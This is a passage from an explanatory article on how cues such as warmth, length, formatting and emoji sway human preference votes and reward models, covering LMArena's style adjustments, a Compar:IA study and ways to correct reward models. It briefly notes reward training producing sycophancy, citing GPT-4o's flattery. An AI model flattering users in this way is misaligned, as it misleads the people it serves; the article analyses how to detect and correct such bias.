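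The correction is only as precise as the estimate of $b$. If the 62% came from 200 comparisons, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 69%. A's corrected win rate could then be anywhere from 46% to 60%, so the evaluator could not tell which system was better. With 2,000 comparisons, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to 51–55%.

A single weight is also accurate only if the cue affects all ratings equally. In the earlier hypothetical example, large eyes raised the share of "good" presses from 80% to 85% for successes and from 40% to 60% for failures. In log-odds, those increases are 0.35 and 0.81. Subtracting their average would penalise the large-eyed robot's successes and leave its failures with some undeserved credit. Separate weights for successes and failures would solve this, but only if the evaluator knows which attempts failed.

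### When good manners and good work go together

Most datasets contain no matched pairs, so evaluators estimate $b$ from ordinary votes. This estimate can be biased if warmth is correlated with quality. Suppose each unit of warmth is worth 0.2 by itself, but a chatbot is warmer when it has found a good answer, so each unit also comes with 0.3 of extra quality. The estimate of $b$ will be about 0.5, and subtracting that much will penalise warm replies by removing the 0.3 that came from quality. If the chatbot instead uses warmth to soften unhelpful answers, the estimate will be too low.

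Giving each system its own $\theta$ deals with part of the problem. If one company's chatbots are both better and warmer than another's, $\theta$ can account for the lasting difference between them, but not for differences between one chatbot's good and bad replies.

The method fails when a cue never varies within a system. If one robot always has large eyes and the other always has small ones, no number of votes can separate the appeal of the eyes from the quality of the work. To separate them, researchers have to swap the robots' faces and collect new ratings.

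Randomising the cue solves both problems. If randomly chosen replies get a warm opening, the warm and plain replies are equally good on average, so the model's estimate of the effect of warmth doesn't include the effect of quality. A company could do this with live users, provided that the added words don't change the advice.

### How LMArena adjusts its rankings

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous replies and asking which is better. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced an adjusted ranking that accounted for length, headers, bold text and lists. The adjustment used relative differences between the two replies, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) counted for more when the replies were short.

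Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which means a reply one standard deviation longer on this measure would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. The other features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may rise together, for example when a reply includes reasoning, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

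LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emoji and tone. A language model sorted the replies into five tones. The coefficients below are adjusted for the chatbots' strength, formatting, length and emoji, but the win rates are not.

| Tone of the reply | Coefficient | Win rate against a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | +0.015 | 59% |
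| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

Cheerful replies did better than neutral ones, but the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the length coefficient of 0.238. The emoji coefficient was close to zero. Very negative replies also did well, and Arena suggests this is because some users had asked for them, with requests such as "Roast me".

Tone may also have been confounded with accuracy. The example negative reply scolds the user and then gets a riddle wrong, saying Sally has seven sisters when she has one. The neutral example also fails its task. Two examples don't show how common such mistakes were, but voters could have rejected such replies for their mistakes rather than their tone.

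The effect of style on ratings can also vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made scores without style adjustment the default for its search ranking in August 2025, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

### Does adjustment make a ranking more accurate?

In *What Wins a Vote?*, dated 30 September 2026, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent compared adjusted and unadjusted rankings with independent tests of capability. They used 137,293 French-language votes that chose a winner on Compar:IA, a French government site where people talk to two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. The formatting analysis uses 137,113 of these votes, across 116 models. The researchers measured only the text voters could see when voting.

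The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raised the odds of winning, after accounting for which model wrote the reply. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
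| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. A reply with many headers usually has bold text too, so if a model measures only headers, its estimate for headers also includes the effect of bold text. In the full analysis, length raised the odds by 8.3% and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%. These effects are modest, since an 11% increase in the odds changes an even contest to about 53 to 47.

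Each model also needs its own strength score. Leaving these scores out of the full analysis raised the estimated effect of bold text from 11.0% to 29.1%. Models that people preferred also tended to use more formatting, so the higher estimate included the effects of other differences between models.

Emoji are the closest thing to a social cue in this list. They raised the odds by 2.4% when people voted after a single message and by 6.0% in longer conversations. For bold text, the increase fell from 30.1% to 7.4%. People might rely less on layout as they learn more about a chatbot, but they also chose whether to continue, so the two kinds of conversation may differ in other ways.

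Adjusting for formatting alone changed the ratings only slightly overall; the old and new ratings correlated at 0.985. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, with gpt-oss-120b falling 48 places and GPT-5.3 rising 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared each ranking with seven capability benchmarks that don't use people's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put the models in the same order.

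| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

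Adjustment did not bring the rankings closer to these benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, and the full adjustment lowered six, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The seven comparisons share the same votes and many of the same models, so the consistent declines are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

The adjustment may move the ranking away from benchmark results because capable models also organise their answers better, so it removes real information about quality. But the benchmarks cover subjects such as advanced mathematics and programming, and a ranking could match them less closely while becoming a better guide to everyday help. The main index also omits some of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3, which went from 47th to 1st after adjustment on the live site in July 2026, and Mistral Medium, which went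 from 2nd to 28th.

The researchers also compared Compar:IA's rankings with LMArena's. Adjusting for formatting slightly raised all four correlations, though again not significantly. The researchers recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that vary the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

### Correcting the reward model

Adjusting a ranking changes how people compare finished systems, but to change what a system learns, developers have to correct the reward model that scores it during training.

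A developer can correct for social cues by training the reward model on counterfactual pairs, each made up of a response and a copy with a cue added or removed. The developer marks each pair as a tie, which teaches the model to give both versions the same score.

A few such pairs won't cancel a bias in the original votes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between equally good replies, and the warm reply wins 62% of them. Adding 1,000 ties lowers its overall share of wins to 56%, so the weight on warmth falls from 0.49 to 0.24. Reducing that weight to 0.05 would take about 9,000 ties, or fewer if they count more heavily in training. The rewriting also has to preserve the reply's content. If the warm version contains an extra piece of useful advice, marking the pair as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore that advice.

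The different kind of counterfactual pair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* helped with jargon but not with sycophancy.

Hiding the cue from the reward model does not undo its effect on the ratings. If people rated only the large-eyed robot in the earlier example, a reward model given only the toy's position would still learn the narrower gap between ratings for success and failure.

Developers can also split the reward model into a quality score and a style score that together predict people's choices. They then train the policy on quality alone, or on quality plus a chosen amount of style. Training the reward model on ordinary votes doesn't ensure that the two scores separate quality from style, because the quality score can also end up rewarding warmth. Developers can reduce this problem by adding matched pairs, which are two versions of the same response that differ only in style. If both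 versions must have the same quality score, only the style score can account for people preferring one of them.

A partial correction can still be useful. The cue had a weight of 0.5 in the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 replies, and the table shows what happens if a correction changes that weight.

| Weight left on the cue | Gain in quality | Change in cue strength (standard deviations) |
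|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no correction) | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.56 |
| 0 | +0.53 | 0 |
| −0.3 (overcorrected) | +0.38 | −1.25 |

Removing four-fifths of the weight recovers nearly all the lost quality. In the last row, the developer subtracts 0.8 when the true weight is 0.5. Quality still improves more than it would without a correction, but the chosen replies become much colder than average.

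### Allowing for differences between raters

People may respond to the same cue differently, so a developer could also model the raters. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in a university building to rate simulated robots assembling nuts or preparing coffee. Each person watched six attempts by robots with different amounts of training. The robot paused after every 30 actions, and the person rated it from −2 to +2. Participants also answered questions about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality.

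The researchers trained one program to predict ratings from a computed measure of the robot's performance, and another from that measure plus the questionnaire.

| Prediction | Performance only | Performance and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rating on the five-point scale | 32.6% correct | 55.8% correct |
| Positive or negative | 79.4% correct | 87.0% correct |

The questionnaire clearly helped, but the program may have used the answers to identify individual people rather than to learn how traits affect ratings. Fang and colleagues split the 4,655 ratings at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. With 28 questions and only 46 people, the answers probably identified almost everyone, so the program could have learned each person's rating habits. Testing it on new people would show whether it had learned something more general.

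The experiment did not vary the robot's face or manner, so it provides no evidence about social cues. To correct for a cue, a developer would need to know how much it sways each rater. Individual estimates would be imprecise. If someone chose the version with the cue in 62 of 100 matched pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that person's $b$ would be roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A sensible model would therefore pull each estimate towards the group average.

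Comparing raters with each other also cannot reveal a bias they all share. Stochastic TAMER could detect such a bias, but only on tasks that have their own reward, separate from the human ratings.

### Auditing the state of the raters

The same person may also respond differently to a cue after a distressing day at work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Some paid raters may judge conversations about abuse or suicide, or move between rating chatbots and moderating violent material. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

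They show how such a bias could spread with a simple calculation. Suppose 20% of the votes come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall share of votes for that reply rises by

$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

If the replies were otherwise evenly matched, the comforting reply's share of preferences would rise from 50% to 53%, and the reward model would score it about 0.12 higher. With the drift penalty of 0.33 from the earlier example, training would then raise the odds of producing it rather than the other reply by about 44%.

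Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar judgments, so a dataset can be less informative than its size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the actual figure for this kind of work.

Checking a reward model against other choices by the same strained raters would not reveal the bias, just as thumbs ratings did not reveal GPT-4o's flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose auditing chatbots' replies directly. Their audit uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early a reply validates the user and the ratio of validation to practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style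 should be strongest in replies to distressed users, rather than slightly raised in every reply.

The paper describes a planned pilot on three versions of one open model but reports no results. Even a clear pattern would not show that the raters' state caused it, because a company might have deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort distressed users.

A more direct test would be to show raters similar matched pairs at the start and end of a shift. If they chose the warmer version 55% of the time in the morning and 65% in the evening, $b$ would have risen from 0.20 to 0.62. The developer could then correct the morning and evening votes by different amounts, or shorten the shifts. Randomly varying the material raters worked on beforehand would help separate the effect of distress from ordinary tiredness, but deliberately exposing them to disturbing material would raise ethical problems.

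### Deciding which cues to remove

Even a perfect estimate of $b$ doesn't show how much of it to subtract. Suppose people value courtesy for its own sake, and that this accounts for an amount $c$ of its weight. The reward is then

$$r = q + b\,s = (q + c\,s) + (b - c)\,s$$

The first term on the right is quality with courtesy included, and the second is undeserved credit. Any value of $c$ gives the same total reward and predicts the same votes. Randomising the cue can show that courtesy raises a reply's score by 0.49, but not how much of that increase, if any, is a mistake.

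Evidence that courtesy makes people more likely to believe false answers would partly settle whether to correct ratings for it. But someone who knows two answers are equally accurate and still prefers the courteous one isn't making a factual mistake.

In May 2026 Arena began correcting for raters' tendency to favour the reply on the left in one type of comparison. This correction is easy to justify, because a reply's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. At the same time, Arena began correcting for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of a conversation. The justification here is less clear, because a reply that follows on smoothly may also be more useful.

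Other choices depend on what the ranking is for. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Adjusting for loading time makes sense when comparing the quality of the text, but a person in a hurry would count speed as part of good service. LMSYS acknowledged that deciding which factors distort the comparison (confounders) is partly "up to our interpretation".

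An evaluator should decide which cues to correct for, and explain why, before seeing the adjusted results. Otherwise, a company could try several adjustments and publish the one that favours its own system.
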